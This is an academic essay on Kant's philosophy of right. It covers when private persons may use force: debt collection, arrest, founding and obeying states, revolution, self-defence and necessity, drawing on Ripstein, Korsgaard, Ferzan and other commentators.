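Gardner (2010), in *Justification under Authority*, treats self-defence and arrest separately. Someone who fights off a mugger uses a permission. She exercises no authority over anybody, and a court will decide afresh whether her force was necessary and proportionate. An arrest, by contrast, gives the person arrested a duty not to resist and bystanders a duty not to obstruct. The power to impose these duties is a legal power, but a person can have a legal power without holding an office. Gardner adds that in modern common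 law the citizen's power of arrest is the basic one and police powers are extensions of it, so it makes little sense to derive the citizen's power from police powers.

Gardner also turns the privatisation argument around. If a citizen who defends a stranger is doing police work, then the state has already privatised some of it, and Gardner asks why it should be more than a practical question how much further to go. One answer, in Thorburn's later article, is that the state doesn't choose to delegate self-defence but has to accept it, because the alternative is to sacrifice the victim.

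Kant's argument requires less than Thorburn claims. People need no authorisation to defend their own bodies, so there is no reason to treat them as officials when they do. Arrest does need authorisation, because it puts others under new duties, but Eva's case has already shown that a private person can use a power that everyone has conferred. The arrester is admittedly closer to George than Eva is, because she may use her power only to bring someone before the law, not for her own purposes. Whether to call her an official during the arrest seems mostly a question of words. Neither answer helps Clara, because no law gave her a power to collect debts.

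Gardner and Kantians disagree more deeply about office itself. Gardner thinks that becoming an official changes one's duties in the way that becoming a foster parent does. Other things being equal, a killing by a police officer on duty is graver than the same killing by a passer-by, because the officer does the opposite of what she is there to do. But on his view the same morality applies to everybody, and holding an office is just one of the circumstances that affect what a person ought to do. If that is right, other circumstances, such as being the only competent person nearby, might sometimes justify acts that are usually justified by holding an office. A Kantian has to deny this, at least for debts and property, and the dispute about arrest does not settle the matter.

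### Guillery's objection

James Madison wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Kant held in 1797 that even angels would need one, and Pettit argues for the same conclusion from his idea of freedom as the absence of domination. In *Domination and Enforcement*, Daniel Guillery agrees with Madison.

Pettit imagines a stateless society in which everyone is morally good, so the strong leave the weak alone and the rich help the poor. But the weak still depend on the good will of the strong, who could stop being good at any time. Pettit says a state would make the weak freer even if nobody's behaviour changed. It would remove their dependence, because the threat of enforcement means that respecting others is no longer up to the strong.

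Guillery repairs this argument before attacking it. Thomas Simpson had objected that states can't remove domination, because citizens who can restrain their government can also gang up on any one of them. They needn't organise beforehand, just as strangers on a beach can form a chain to save a swimmer none of them could reach alone. Pettit and Frank Lovett replied that a crowd has this power only if its members would know of one another's wishes and have a plan for acting on them. Guillery doubts this reply and suggests a better one, that only unequal dependence matters. If we are all equally at one another's mercy, nobody has an inferior standing.

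On this version Pettit's society of good people does have a problem, because some of them will be stronger than others, and organised groups will be stronger still. A state can restrain both, but it is itself the strongest organised group. It improves on the stateless society only if its citizens control it in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's good will.

Guillery argues that constitutions and divided powers make it unlikely that a state will turn on a minority but can't rule it out, because enough officials could override the safeguards if they wanted to. Abuse was already unlikely in the stateless society of good people. Pettit's last resort is the public's readiness to resist. But Ben can't resist a government by himself. He needs many others to take his side, and whether they do is up to them. In the stateless society, he could equally have counted on his good neighbours to help him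 against a bully. So the state may do a great deal for freedom among people as they are, but only because of their failings. Guillery does not recommend abolishing it.

Guillery aims this argument at Pettit and only suggests, in his notes, that it also works against Kant. He observes there that citizens depend on officials who could ignore the law, and that although other officials would probably stop them, good people without a state would stop rule-breakers too. He is also very sceptical that depending on an omnilateral will, if that idea makes sense at all, is any less troubling than depending on a unilateral one.

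The best Kantian reply is that Kant objected to Clara's lack of authority, not to Ben's dependence on her good will. George could abuse his office, but that doesn't make his lawful visit a private act. If he does abuse it, he acts without authority, as Clara did, and Ben can object on that ground. A state can therefore turn enforcement from a private act into a public one, even though everyone still relies on other people's decency as much as before.

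This reply protects the distinction between George and Clara, but it may not be enough to justify a state. Guillery's stateless society can have elaborate rules, procedures for changing them and institutions to apply them, all of which people follow willingly. It lacks only a body that claims the exclusive right to use force. On Ripstein's reading, Kant holds that such rules have no authority because anyone may withdraw from them. But if these good people believe, correctly, that they may not withdraw, they already seem to have public law and public judges. Kant's reason for adding a monopoly of force would then have to be that people need assurance.

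The objection has force here. Eva had no duty to risk her tools on David's honesty. Once there is a constable, their safety depends on the constable's honesty, then on that of the constable's superiors, and in the end on people whom nobody supervises. A Kantian can say that an official who fails her violates a duty of office, but where there are binding rules, David also violates a duty if he takes her spade. The remaining reason to prefer the constable is that constables are more reliable than neighbours. This is often true, but we learn it from experience, and Kant said the argument did not need that kind of support.

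Guillery's doubt about the omnilateral will is harder to answer, because nobody can observe a will of all. Ben can only look for signs of it. He can ask whether the law existed before his quarrel with Anna, whether it also binds George's friends, whether the judge was free to rule against Anna, and whether George has to answer for his mistakes. Real officials meet these conditions to varying degrees, and the less they meet them, the more an official act like George's resembles a private one like Clara's.

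## The duty to enter a civil condition and to uphold it

If officials can do what Clara cannot, people who have no officials ought to establish them. Kant makes this a command in section 42 (6:307) and calls it the postulate of public right. People who cannot avoid living side by side "ought to leave the state of nature" and together enter a rightful condition, in which each can enjoy their rights.

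Kant says that the ground of this postulate can be found in the concept of right. Given what he has argued so far, the derivation goes roughly like this:

1. Each person has a right to independence, and people must be able to own things and make binding agreements.
2. Without public law, nobody can settle or enforce claims to such things except by imposing a private will on others.
3. So people who deal with one another outside public law leave each other's rights to whoever is stronger or more stubborn.
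4. Someone who cannot avoid the others can stop doing this only by joining them under public law.

Because of the last step, the duty falls on Frida, who meets her neighbours every week. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant lets the neighbours of someone like her require her either to join them in a civil condition or to move away. Moving frees her from the duty only if she can find somewhere empty, and the earth's surface is finite, so the duty eventually falls on nearly everyone.

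Kant seems to have thought that he had discovered this duty. Capps and Rivers report that in 1784 he told his students that nobody had yet recognised it as our most basic positive obligation, though Hobbes and Rousseau had some thoughts in that direction. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same lectures that by nature nobody is obliged to enter civil society, and it gives some support to Gregory's suspicion that the lectures were never simply Lockean. Capps and Rivers also note that the earlier writings and lectures speak of a "principle" of public right, which becomes a "postulate" only in the *Doctrine of Right*. They think the new word adds something, because a postulate is a presupposition that reason cannot do without. On their reading, people should also use this one to understand the faulty legal systems they already live under as attempts at a rightful condition.

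### Why the duty does not rest on prudence or consent

*Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2025), the closing chapter of a volume on Kant's political theory, argues that Kant can't have meant the duty to enter a civil condition as prudential advice. Hobbes could give Frida that advice, since she and everybody else would be safer with a court than without one, but it would lapse if she had high walls and guard dogs. Kant recognises only two sorts of practical reason, prudence and morality, and prudence gives people rules of thumb that they may drop when doing so benefits them. Prudence also couldn't explain why Frida's neighbours may force her to join. It is prudent to save for your old age, but that doesn't entitle your neighbour to make you do it.

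The difference also affects how much land Eva may fence before there is any law. It would be prudent for her to take as much as she can defend. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* explains that Kant lets her hold land provisionally only if she takes it with a view to a civil condition, and only as much as is compatible with laws everyone could agree to. If she encloses the valley's only spring because her dogs can guard it, she probably fails this test.

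Kant classes the duty to leave the state of nature as a duty of right, or juridical duty, so others may force a person to fulfill it. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* objects that the duty to set up a state can't be juridical, because that would lead to an infinite regress. If a juridical duty needs a state to enforce it, the duty to create the first state would need an earlier state. So at some point people have to act simply because they see that they ought to.

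The disagreement here is smaller than it seems. Suppose thirty households live in the valley. If twenty-nine of them have founded a court, they can make Frida's household answer to it, and in that sense her duty is enforceable. If all thirty are happy without a court, nobody is left to force them to found one, and Kant can only appeal to their consciences. He faces the same difficulty once a state exists, because no one stands above its rulers to make them govern justly.

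Frida already has a duty to live under law, so her neighbours don't have to ask for her consent, just as Anna doesn't have to ask Ben whether he agrees to owe her money before she takes him to court. Locke, by contrast, thought people leave the state of nature only by consenting to do so. Mallard (2011), in *Freedom Under the Law*, a thesis on Kant and revolution, describes Kant's "original contract", which nobody actually signed, as a tool of reason that does not base obligation on actual or hypothetical consent. Legislators use the idea to test their laws, by asking whether a whole people could have agreed to them. Because obligation doesn't rest on consent, citizens who withdraw theirs are not freed from their government, a consequence Locke would have disliked.

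### Forcing a neighbour to join

In section 8 (6:256), Kant argues that if it is to be possible to own external things, anyone in a dispute about ownership must be permitted to make the other party join him in a civil constitution. Section 15 limits this to the force needed to leave the state of nature. So when Frida and David quarrel over a ditch, the neighbours may bring her before the court and hold her to its verdict. But they may not seize her farm as a penalty for staying out of the civil condition so long, or decide the dispute themselves on the grounds that doing so founds a state.

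But nobody authorised the neighbours to do even this much. They founded the court, and none of them had any power over Frida to give it. They also decided by themselves that she can't avoid them, that their court is a proper one and that force is necessary. This looks like what Clara did to Ben.

One reply is that the two kinds of force do different things. When Clara empties the drawer, she enforces her own judgment about what Ben must hand over and when. The neighbours leave the question of who owns the ditch to a judge, whose ruling will bind David and themselves as much as Frida. This is why it matters that Kant says people enter the civil condition "along with" those they force. So the neighbours don't impose their own view of who owns the ditch, but they have still decided for Frida that she must accept a judge, and this judge in particular.

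A Kantian can add that Frida has no right to stay outside the civil condition, so those who force her to join take nothing that is hers. But that argument alone would also let Anna take back the 500 euros herself, since Ben had no right to keep them. Anna's claim to the money can wait for a court, and on Ripstein's reading it has to, while Frida's duty to accept a court can't wait for one in the same way. Ripstein holds that public powers are morally required even though no private person has them, and people could never set them up if they first needed public permission.

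I think this account correctly explains why there must be such a permission, but it leaves open who may use it. If Frida and six families on her side of the valley found their own court, with her cousin as judge, and invite everyone else to submit to it, then each side may force the other to join, and nothing at 6:256 favours either. Kant could say that both sides should accept any court that is really common to all, and that a side does wrong if it holds out just to keep its own judge. But each side will have to judge for itself whether the other's court is really common.

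Perhaps a court can acquire its authority after it is set up. Kant accepted that most states began in violence or injustice, and as Søsveen (2023) notes in *Can Civil Disobedience be Justified through a Kantian Theory?*, he did not think this made them illegitimate. Once a common court is working, its judgments bind Frida however it came about. This is a good reason to keep paying taxes today despite a conquest nine centuries ago, but it doesn't show that the conquerors were entitled to conquer.

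Kant's ban on enforcing one's private judgment therefore has an exception for force that brings people under a common judge. Without it, nobody could reach a condition in which the ban can be kept. But founders take a risk, because the exception covers their force only if the court they set up really is a common judge. If the valley's court turns out to be controlled by its three richest families, the people who dragged Frida before it have simply overpowered her.

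### Living under laws one thinks mistaken

Most people never face Frida's choice, because they grow up under public law. For them the duty to enter a civil condition becomes a duty to maintain the one they are in.

In the town with a court, this requires people like Clara to leave debts to the judge and the bailiff. It also requires people who lose a case to obey the ruling, even if it is wrong. Suppose Ben did settle his debt by mending Anna's roof, and everyone who was there knows it, but the judge doesn't believe the witnesses and orders him to pay. Ben may appeal. If he loses again, he has to hand over 500 euros that he doesn't owe, because the court's authority doesn't depend on its being right.

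Unjust laws are harder to accept than mistaken verdicts. Kant's examples include rulers who distribute taxes or military service unequally. In a passage quoted in *Kant and Revolution* (Wonicki, 2023), he says that subjects may oppose this by complaints but not by resistance. So a farmer who owes a tax from which the mayor's friends are exempt should pay it and protest. Kant defends the "freedom of the pen" in his essay on theory and practice, and in his essay on enlightenment he argues that people must always be free to use their reason publicly, even to criticise the laws in force. He calls what an official does at his post a "private" use of reason, which the state may restrict. George, the bailiff, can't refuse to collect a debt because he thinks the lending laws are too harsh on borrowers, but he can write a pamphlet saying so after work.

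Wit (1999), in *Kant and the Limits of Civil Obedience*, goes further, holding that respect for the law requires people to speak out for reform. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* says only that citizens perhaps have a moral obligation to petition, and places most of the responsibility for reform on those in power. Kant asked them to be "moral politicians" and to improve the constitution even when this goes against their own interests.

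Kant also limits the duty to obey the state. In an appendix to the *Doctrine of Right*, he says that people must obey the authorities in whatever does not conflict with inner morality. His example in the *Critique of Practical Reason* is a prince who threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against someone innocent. The man ought to refuse, but Kant does not permit him to use force to stop the prince.

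This puts people in a difficult position under a ruler who bans pamphlets. According to Mallard, the Kant scholar Lewis White Beck thought that the duty to work for a better constitution then conflicts with the duty to obey. Beck held that for Kant the duty to obey must take priority because it is a perfect duty, one that leaves no latitude in how to fulfil it. Mallard replies that there is no conflict, because in Kant's philosophy of history humanity is guaranteed to make progress even under tyrants. I doubt this would satisfy the author of a banned pamphlet, who may die long before any progress comes.

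### No right to revolution

Kant calls revolution wrong in the highest degree, the phrase he also uses for people's choice to stay in the state of nature. He prohibits revolution without exception, even in response to what people consider an "unbearable abuse" of supreme authority.

Kant has two main arguments against a legal right to revolution. The first is that a constitution containing such a right would contradict itself, because it would provide that its highest authority was not the highest. If the people and the sovereign disagreed about whether the sovereign had gone too far, somebody would have to decide between them. If the people decided, they would be judging their own case. If a third body decided, it would be the real sovereign, and the same question would arise about a right to resist it.

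In the second argument, Kant appeals to the duty to leave the state of nature. People can act as one only through public institutions. When rebels destroy these, there is for a time no people with a common will, only individuals with private wills, and the rebels have returned everyone to the condition that all of them had a duty to leave. Their hope of building something better doesn't justify this, because nobody's rights are secure in the meantime. Mallard stresses that Kant is making a conceptual claim, not predicting riots.

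The first argument succeeds, but it proves less than Kant wanted. It shows that no legal system can include a right to overthrow itself, but few revolutionaries have thought they were exercising a legal right. Kant's case against revolution therefore depends mainly on the second argument, which applies only to acts that dissolve public authority. Kant says that the legislature may depose the ruler who carries out its laws but may not punish him. So a parliament that lawfully removes a president is not carrying out a revolution in Kant's sense.

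This helps to explain how Kant could condemn revolution and yet sympathise with the French one. Søsveen reports that the political theorist Reidar Maliks separates the events of 1789 from those of 1792. In 1789 Louis XVI handed over power to an assembly. He believed he could take it back when the assembly had done its work, but a person cannot lend sovereignty, so from then on the assembly was sovereign. On this reading the change was closer to a reform, and Kant could approve of it. In 1792 people overthrew the constitution by force. The king's trial and execution followed, and Kant thought this the worst part, because the court claimed to do justice while punishing him for things he had done as sovereign, when no court had authority over him. Søsveen doubts that events in 1789 were orderly enough to leave the state intact. Mallard's simpler explanation is that Kant admired the revolutionaries'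 ideals without approving of what they did.

Kant also holds that once a revolution has succeeded, people must obey the new government. Someone who committed treason by joining the revolution could therefore be a lawful minister days later. This result is uncomfortable, but it follows from his view that a state's legitimacy doesn't depend on how it began.

### States that are not civil conditions

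The discussion so far assumes that there is a state to obey. In his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant sorts political conditions by whether they have law, freedom and force. A republic has all three. Despotism has law and force without freedom, anarchy has law and freedom without force, and barbarism has force without law or freedom.

Ripstein applies this classification to Nazi Germany. Bertram (2010) summarises the idea in *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism*. A despotic state may be unjust and oppressive, but it protects everyone's person and property most of the time. Its subjects may petition but must comply. Under barbarism, gangsters use the machinery of a state to exercise arbitrary power, and there is no sovereign to rebel against. People who fight such a regime are in the position of Frida's neighbours, who may use force to bring others into a civil condition. On this account, the people who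 hid Anne Frank's family disobeyed no law that could bind them, though Søsveen discusses them as a possible case of civil disobedience.

If a regime's legitimacy does not depend on its origins, the Nazis' mostly legal rise to office does not show that they were a legitimate state rather than a gang. Their continued use of decrees and courts does not show it either, because an official decree that declares some people to have no rights at all does not secure rights under a common law.

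Byrd and Hruschka, who also discuss Nazi Germany, reach a similar conclusion from the idea of the original contract. Mallard reports them as holding that some violations of people's inalienable rights are so gross that they turn a legal state back into a non-legal one, though nobody can specify the exact point at which this happens. Wonicki attributes to them the much stronger view that people have no obligation to any state that is not a republic. Kant can't have believed that, because it would mean that hardly anyone in Europe in 1797 was obliged to obey their government.

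Mallard rejects the whole approach as un-Kantian, arguing that there are no rights without political society and no political society without a head of state, so a people who declare that their ruler has lost his authority return themselves to the state of nature. But this assumes that they had left it. Kant may have seen this point himself. Beck, in *Kant and the Right of Revolution*, quotes a passage in which Kant says that the people may not rebel except in cases that "cannot at all come forward in a civil union". His examples are forcing a religion on people, compelling them to commit unnatural sins, and assassination, followed by "etc., etc." This most naturally means that rulers who do such things are not running a civil union. However, some of the examples are rather mild by twentieth-century standards, and if forcing a religion on people is enough to rule out a civil union, many of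 Kant's contemporaries were living under barbarism.

Bertram thinks the distinction is too blunt to be of much use. He asks whether someone in Madrid around 1950 had to put up with Franco. He also points out that a state can be a civil condition for some of its people and barbaric towards others, as the United States was before the Civil War. He asks whether, if enslaved people could rise up, a white citizen of New York could join them or still owed obedience to a government that protected white New Yorkers quite well. Jon Mandle replies that the theory is supposed to identify the relevant considerations, not supply a formula, but that a slaveholding society is certainly barbaric.

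Mandle is right about slavery. The New Yorker's position remains unclear, because the courts in New York did settle disputes over debts and ditches, and it is hard to believe that slavery in Georgia released everyone in Manhattan from paying what they owed. It seems that the New Yorker still had to obey the ordinary law there, but not a law that required returning people who had escaped. Varden (2025), in *Kant on Political Obligations*, argues that Kant's a priori theory can't fully settle what people owe to the oppressive states they have inherited, and that philosophers also need to think about situations with no good way out.

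Maliks raises the more basic problem of who judges whether a regime is a bad state or no state at all. The regime will always claim to be a state, and no higher court can rule on the matter, so each person has to decide privately, which is what public law was meant to make unnecessary. Wonicki raises the same problem for Byrd and Hruschka, arguing that authority can't depend on the private judgment of those subject to it.

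A defender of the distinction should admit that private judgment returns here. This is hard to avoid, because even people who obey have made a judgment. When a man in uniform orders Ben out of his house, Ben has to decide whether the man is an officer or an impostor, and he can't ask the man's superiors to settle it if they might be impostors too. But judging whether there is a judge is different from judging a case that a judge could hear, since Ben can think the court is wrong about his debt and still recognize that it is a court.

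The danger is that anyone who hates a government will call it barbaric. Some of the relevant facts are fairly public, such as whether the law binds officials and whether anyone may kill or rob certain people with no prospect of a remedy. These facts leave little doubt that Nazi Germany was barbaric and that a country that merely has an unfair tax code is not. They do not settle much about Madrid in 1950. Someone who took up arms there in good faith, but was wrong to think the regime barbaric, would have done what Kant considers the worst thing a subject can do.

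### Korsgaard's good revolutionary

Christine Korsgaard (2008), in *Taking the Law into Our Own Hands*, agrees with Kant that revolution violates a duty of justice. On her account, a revolution could be just only if the general will supported it, and the government speaks for that will. But she distinguishes the duties of justice, which require people to obey, from the virtue of justice. Someone with the virtue makes human rights her end, and this normally gives her another reason to obey, since people can have secure rights only under law.

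Caring about rights and obeying the law conflict when a government uses the law to attack the rights it exists to protect. Mallard relates one of Korsgaard's examples, South Africa under apartheid, which abused its citizens through proper legal forms and in the language of rights. Korsgaard calls this perverted justice, as opposed to imperfect justice. Every government is imperfect, so if imperfection were reason enough to revolt, people could always do so. But when justice is perverted, a person who cares about rights fails to uphold them if she obeys and violates her duty if she rebels. She may then take the law into her own hands, although she has no right to.

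Korsgaard compares the revolutionary to someone who stops another person from destroying himself. Respect for his autonomy is a reason to let him choose, but it also makes it impossible to stand by and watch. Søsveen finds the comparison weak. When people override someone's choices for his own sake, it is usually because he can no longer think clearly, and often a doctor has confirmed this. A revolutionary has no comparable standing towards her fellow citizens.

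Readers disagree about how much Korsgaard claims. Mallard takes her to offer a moral justification for revolt. Søsveen thinks she argues only for an exemption from the ethical duty not to revolt. Korsgaard's own summary is weaker still, that the good revolutionary "may be driven" to act. The weaker versions fit better with her agreement that there is no right to revolution. On any of these readings, the good revolutionary can't tell the soldiers she is fighting that they have a duty to let her pass.

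Flikschuh (2008), in *Sidestepping morality*, replies that revolutionaries "make private judgements about what is just for everyone else" (quoted in Søsveen). We tend to make allowances for revolutionaries we like, but the Khmer Rouge were revolutionaries too, and if conscience excuses one rebel, it is hard to see how to deny the excuse to others. Flikschuh also thinks Korsgaard blurs the difference between a legitimate but unjust regime and one that is both legitimate and just. People who distinguish the two can work to reform an unjust regime without challenging its authority.

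Korsgaard could answer that the Khmer Rouge do not fit her description, since they did not make human rights their end. That is true, but no court can certify which rebels do fit it, and a rebel's opponents have only the rebel's own claim to rely on. Flikschuh is therefore right that good motives give nobody authority. Korsgaard never said that they did, so the two disagree mainly about whether a good person could ever do something she has no authority to do.

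The appeal to reform, which Søsveen develops into a dilemma, is less convincing. If everyone agrees that a regime is unjust, they can reform it, and if only the revolutionary thinks so, she is imposing her private will. Neither case describes South Africa under apartheid, where most people thought the regime unjust but the law gave them no vote to change it. One might conclude that apartheid was barbaric towards black South Africans, as Mandle says of slaveholding societies. In that case, black South Africans could rightfully force others to join them under a common law, and they did not face Korsgaard's dilemma.

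Korsgaard's dilemma would then arise only for people whose government secures everyone's basic rights but still uses its courts to do something terrible. Kant would tell them to refuse to take part and to protest in public. Korsgaard thinks a good person might do more, but would have to do so without claiming that anyone else was obliged to give way.

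## Force that private persons may still use: self-defence and necessity

Unlike Korsgaard's good revolutionary, who can't tell the soldiers that they have a duty to let her pass, a person fighting off a mugger can tell him that he has a duty to let go. Suppose a man seizes Anna's arm and reaches for her purse, and she hits him with her umbrella until he runs away. Nobody authorised her to use force, and she relied only on her own judgment that he was robbing her. Kant nevertheless thinks that she does him no wrong. Clara, like Anna, was right about the facts, so Kant has to explain why Anna's case is different.

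Anna can say that she is hindering a hindrance to freedom, but Clara could say the same about Ben's refusal to pay. The difference lies in the rights they uphold. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* gives two reasons why the right to one's own body is not provisional. First, nobody has to do anything to acquire it, so Anna doesn't put the man under a new duty, as Eva put David under one with her fence. Second, Anna can't be separated from her body, as Eva can from a spade she leaves by the gate, so the need for assurance about absent things doesn't arise. To uphold this right, Anna only has to keep other people off her body. The same protection covers her purse while she is holding it.

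At 6:235 Kant calls this kind of force by its traditional name, *ius inculpatae tutelae*, the right of blameless defence. He adds that moderation in using it is a matter for ethics, not right. Taken strictly, this means that Anna wouldn't wrong the mugger even if she hit him much harder than she needed to. That is hard to accept, and modern legal systems generally require the force to be reasonable. But Kant makes the remark only in passing, and a legislature could set a stricter limit.

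### When two people defend themselves against each other

Anna's case is easy because everyone can see who the attacker is. Suppose instead that the valley has no court yet, and David is walking through it one night with a scythe over his shoulder. Eva has heard there are robbers about, takes him for one and raises her stick. David sees a stranger about to hit him and swings the handle of the scythe at her. Neither wants to hurt anybody, and each is sure the other started it.

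Ripstein holds that in a state of nature Eva and David are each entitled to judge for themselves whether they are under attack. He derives this from the two duties that also figure in the argument about assurance. The duty of rightful honour means that Eva doesn't have to accept David's word that he is harmless, because that would leave her safety up to him. But she also has a duty not to wrong him, and she wrongs him by hitting him if he is only defending himself. So she has to give David's view some weight and also none, and he has to do the same with hers.

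Ripstein points out that who moved first is a different question from whether defensive force was warranted. Even if a witness saw clearly and everyone agreed that Eva raised her stick before David swung, they could still disagree about whether raising a stick at an armed stranger in the dark is an attack. Actual legal systems suppose that at most one of two fighters is acting in self-defence, and that the other has at best the excuse of an honest mistake. Ripstein thinks this follows from the nature of the right to self-defence, which holds only against an aggressor. But without a judge, Eva and David have to apply this rule themselves, and each will conclude that the other is the aggressor.

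The right of self-defence is very wide where there is no public law. On Ripstein's account, a person who faces apparent aggression in that condition may use force before finding out whether the threat is real. He notes that Kant says something similar about states, which have no common judge and may defend themselves even against aggression they anticipate.

In a civil condition the right to self-defence is much narrower. If David sues Eva for his bruises, she has to prove in court that she was defending herself. If she can't, she is legally an aggressor, however frightened she was. The verdict comes too late to help either of them on the path, and Ripstein admits that it won't always guide the next frightened person. But it settles which of the two has to compensate the other, so their rights become consistent "at the level of repair". In a state of nature, by contrast, a person who fails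 to stop a blow has no enforceable claim to anything afterwards.

### What the theory lacks when only lives are at stake

The fight on the path seems to be an excellent reason for having courts, but Eva and David's need for a judge doesn't give either of them the standing to force the other to appear before one. Ripstein, who rests the duty to live under public law on acquired rights, concedes that there is "no direct argument" from innate right to a civil condition.

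This order of explanation is strange. Most people would say that a community needs courts because its members might kill one another, and that protecting property is less urgent. But on this account, people who could own nothing would have no enforceable duty to set up a court, even if they regularly killed each other in honest self-defence. The theory also restricts private force more when less is at stake. Without public law, Clara may not take 500 euros that Ben admits he owes her, but Eva may kill David if she sincerely believes he is about to kill her.

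The gap matters little in practice for people who live together, because they will own things or make agreements and so will have the duty anyway. It matters more when someone's life is in danger from a person with whom they share no public law. The general objection to private judgment then gives the threatened person little reason to hold back, because the theory has already allowed them to judge for themselves.

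Kant's remarks about states offer a partial repair. Ripstein reports that similar difficulties about self-defence between states led Kant to conclude only that states must bring their disputes before a court, not that they need a common government with all the powers of a state. By analogy, Eva and David would have a duty to let somebody judge their quarrel, but not necessarily to live under a legislature. A defender of Kant could try to go further by pointing out that Eva and David may each rightfully resist the other, which was Ripstein's ground for denying that private enforcers have rights in the strict sense. If that is a reason for public law when they are fighting over a spade, it is hard to see why it would not be one when they are fighting for their lives.

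### Telling defence from enforcement

People who use force usually say that they were defending someone, so a theory that permits defence and forbids private enforcement has to be able to tell them apart. Kant doesn't provide a list of tests, but his account suggests three:

1. An attack is under way or about to begin.
2. There is no time for public help to stop it.
3. The person who uses force leaves it to a court to decide afterwards whether she was entitled to.

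The first test follows from the idea of hindering a hindrance, since there is something to hinder only during an attack. It applies with or without a state. The other two apply only under public law, where they keep private judgment from competing with the courts.

Anna's fight with the mugger passes all the tests. He has hold of her arm, the nearest police officer is streets away, and if he complains about his injuries, she will have to answer for them. Even if she panics and runs home instead of waiting for the police, she has only defended herself and still passes the last test. She would fail it if she claimed that her own certainty settled the matter and that no judge was entitled to review it.

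A week later Anna sees the same man outside a café and breaks his nose. He may well deserve it, but he isn't attacking anyone and she could have called the police, so she is punishing him. If she reported the mugging and the police did nothing, one could argue that the state has lost its claim to deal with the matter and that she may now do so. Whether this argument succeeds depends on why self-defence has limits in time. The criminal lawyer George Fletcher holds that the requirement of an imminent attack divides authority between citizens and the state, with citizens keeping the right to use force only where the police can't step in.

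Ferzan, in *Self-Defense and the State*, tests this idea by supposing that the state has failed. If the limits on self-defence merely divided up authority, they should then loosen. Ferzan discusses Bernhard Goetz, who had been mugged before and who shot four youths on the New York subway after one of them asked him for five dollars. Ferzan argues that even if the state had failed to protect Goetz in the past, this wouldn't turn an illegitimate shooting into self-defence. The test is whether he believed that these four were about to rob or kill him. The law also measures defence and punishment differently. It lets people use deadly force to prevent a robbery or a kidnapping, but hardly anyone thinks that a robber should be executed. So if Goetz shot the youths to punish them, the punishment was far harsher than they deserved.

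This fits Kant's view well. Without a state, Anna could have fought the man off, but she would have had no enforceable claim against him a week later. The failure of the police can't give her a right she would have lacked if there had never been any police.

The phrase "about to begin" is harder to apply. Ferzan also discusses Judy Norman, who shot her husband while he slept, after he had beaten and degraded her for years. Whenever she had tried to leave, he had found her, brought her home and beaten her again. Fletcher thinks that she made herself judge and executioner. Ferzan replies that treating such killings simply as vengeance demeans women in Norman's position, but leaves open whether this one was justified. A Kantian could argue that holding someone captive is itself an attack, which continues while the captor is asleep. Few people would tell a hostage to wait until her guard woke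 up. A court would have to decide whether Norman was really a captive in this sense, and it could not do so by asking only whether her husband was about to hit her.

Suppose Clara is passing during the mugging and pulls the man off Anna. Clara isn't under attack herself, so she is using force to uphold another person's right, as she did when she emptied Ben's drawer. Her use of force is easier to justify this time, because Anna may fight off a mugger and can therefore accept help in doing it. Anna had no power to collect the debt by force, so she had none to lend to Clara. Anna can also refuse help, and if she shouts at Clara to stay out of it, Clara probably should.

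Locke allowed such help too, saying in a passage Ferzan quotes that an attacker exposes his life to his victim and to "any one that joins with him in his defence". *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, makes clear that English law also provides for defence of another alongside self-defence. It deals with pre-emptive strikes and revenge under separate headings. Strangers run a greater risk of error. The man holding Anna's arm might be a plain-clothes officer arresting her, and then Clara has to hope that the court accepts her mistake as reasonable.

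People argue fiercely over whether particular acts are self-defence or vigilantism. Siegel, in *Vigilantism and Political Vision*, argues that the two are distinct, but similar enough that calling an act one can conceal that it was the other. George Zimmerman, who killed the teenager Trayvon Martin in 2012, was exonerated on grounds of self-defence, but some observers still call him a vigilante. Siegel sees the opposite mistake in the case of Chrystul Kizer, a trafficked teenager who shot her abuser in 2018, which the prosecutor called "vigilante justice". Such disputes are a good reason to insist on the third test, although a court can also get the label wrong.

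### The shipwrecked sailor

A person can also need to use force against somebody who isn't attacking anyone. In Kant's example, a drowning man pushes another shipwrecked man off a plank and takes his place. Jurists had claimed a "right of necessity" for such cases. Kant thinks there is no such right, because the man on the plank has done the other no harm. He wasn't hindering anyone's freedom by floating there, so pushing him off doesn't remove a hindrance to freedom. If he fights back, he is acting in self-defence.

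Kant doesn't think the survivor should be punished, however. The threat of a death sentence could not deter him, because execution would be uncertain and drowning is certain. So Kant holds that the act is exempt from punishment but not free from blame, and he accuses the jurists of confusing the two. He writes that no necessity could "make what is wrong lawful".

Kant's plank passage is hard to reconcile with his claim that punishment must never be merely a means to some further good. Campbell (2024) sets out the conflict in *Followability, Necessity, and Excuse*. Kant says that courts must punish a criminal only because he has committed a crime, and that every murderer must die. If so, it shouldn't matter whether the threat of execution could have stopped the man in the water. But if punishment is partly meant to deter, as the passage suggests, the man escapes the penalty that Kant elsewhere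 says is the only way to respect him as the author of his deed.

Campbell tries to reconcile the two using Onora O'Neill's "followability requirement". Campbell argues that a state's coercive laws have authority only if they represent the general will, so that each citizen has sufficient reason to follow them. The survivor's fear would then be relevant to whether the law can properly be applied to him at all, not just to whether hanging him would do any good.

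*Life or Death on a Plank* (2005), a reply to Ripstein's defence of the passage, challenges the assumption that the law guides people only by frightening them. A drowning sailor might leave the plank alone because he knows that the law forbids killing an innocent man, even if he expects never to face a court. And if people were always exempt from punishment when no threat could deter them, an army could hardly punish a soldier who ran from certain death. Kant's claim that the survivor acts wrongly is much more secure than his explanation of why nobody may punish him.

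The first claim matters most for private force. Suppose the hiker who let himself into Eva's hut had been caught in a blizzard and would otherwise have frozen. Many people would say he was entitled to go in. Kant's text suggests that he wronged her, though no sensible court would punish him. Modern law sometimes takes a middle course. Ferzan notes that it may justify someone in choosing the lesser evil but still require him to compensate the person who bears the loss. By contrast, nobody thinks Anna has to pay the mugger's medical bills. So even a legal system that treats the hiker more leniently than Kant did can distinguish him from someone repelling an attack.

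### Whether imposing a risk is an attack

Henrik lives next door to Anna and keeps forty kilos of old mining explosives in his cellar. He wishes her no harm and thinks he stores them safely, but Anna can't sleep. If storing them counts as attacking her, she may break in and soak them. If it doesn't, she would be doing to him roughly what Clara did to Ben.

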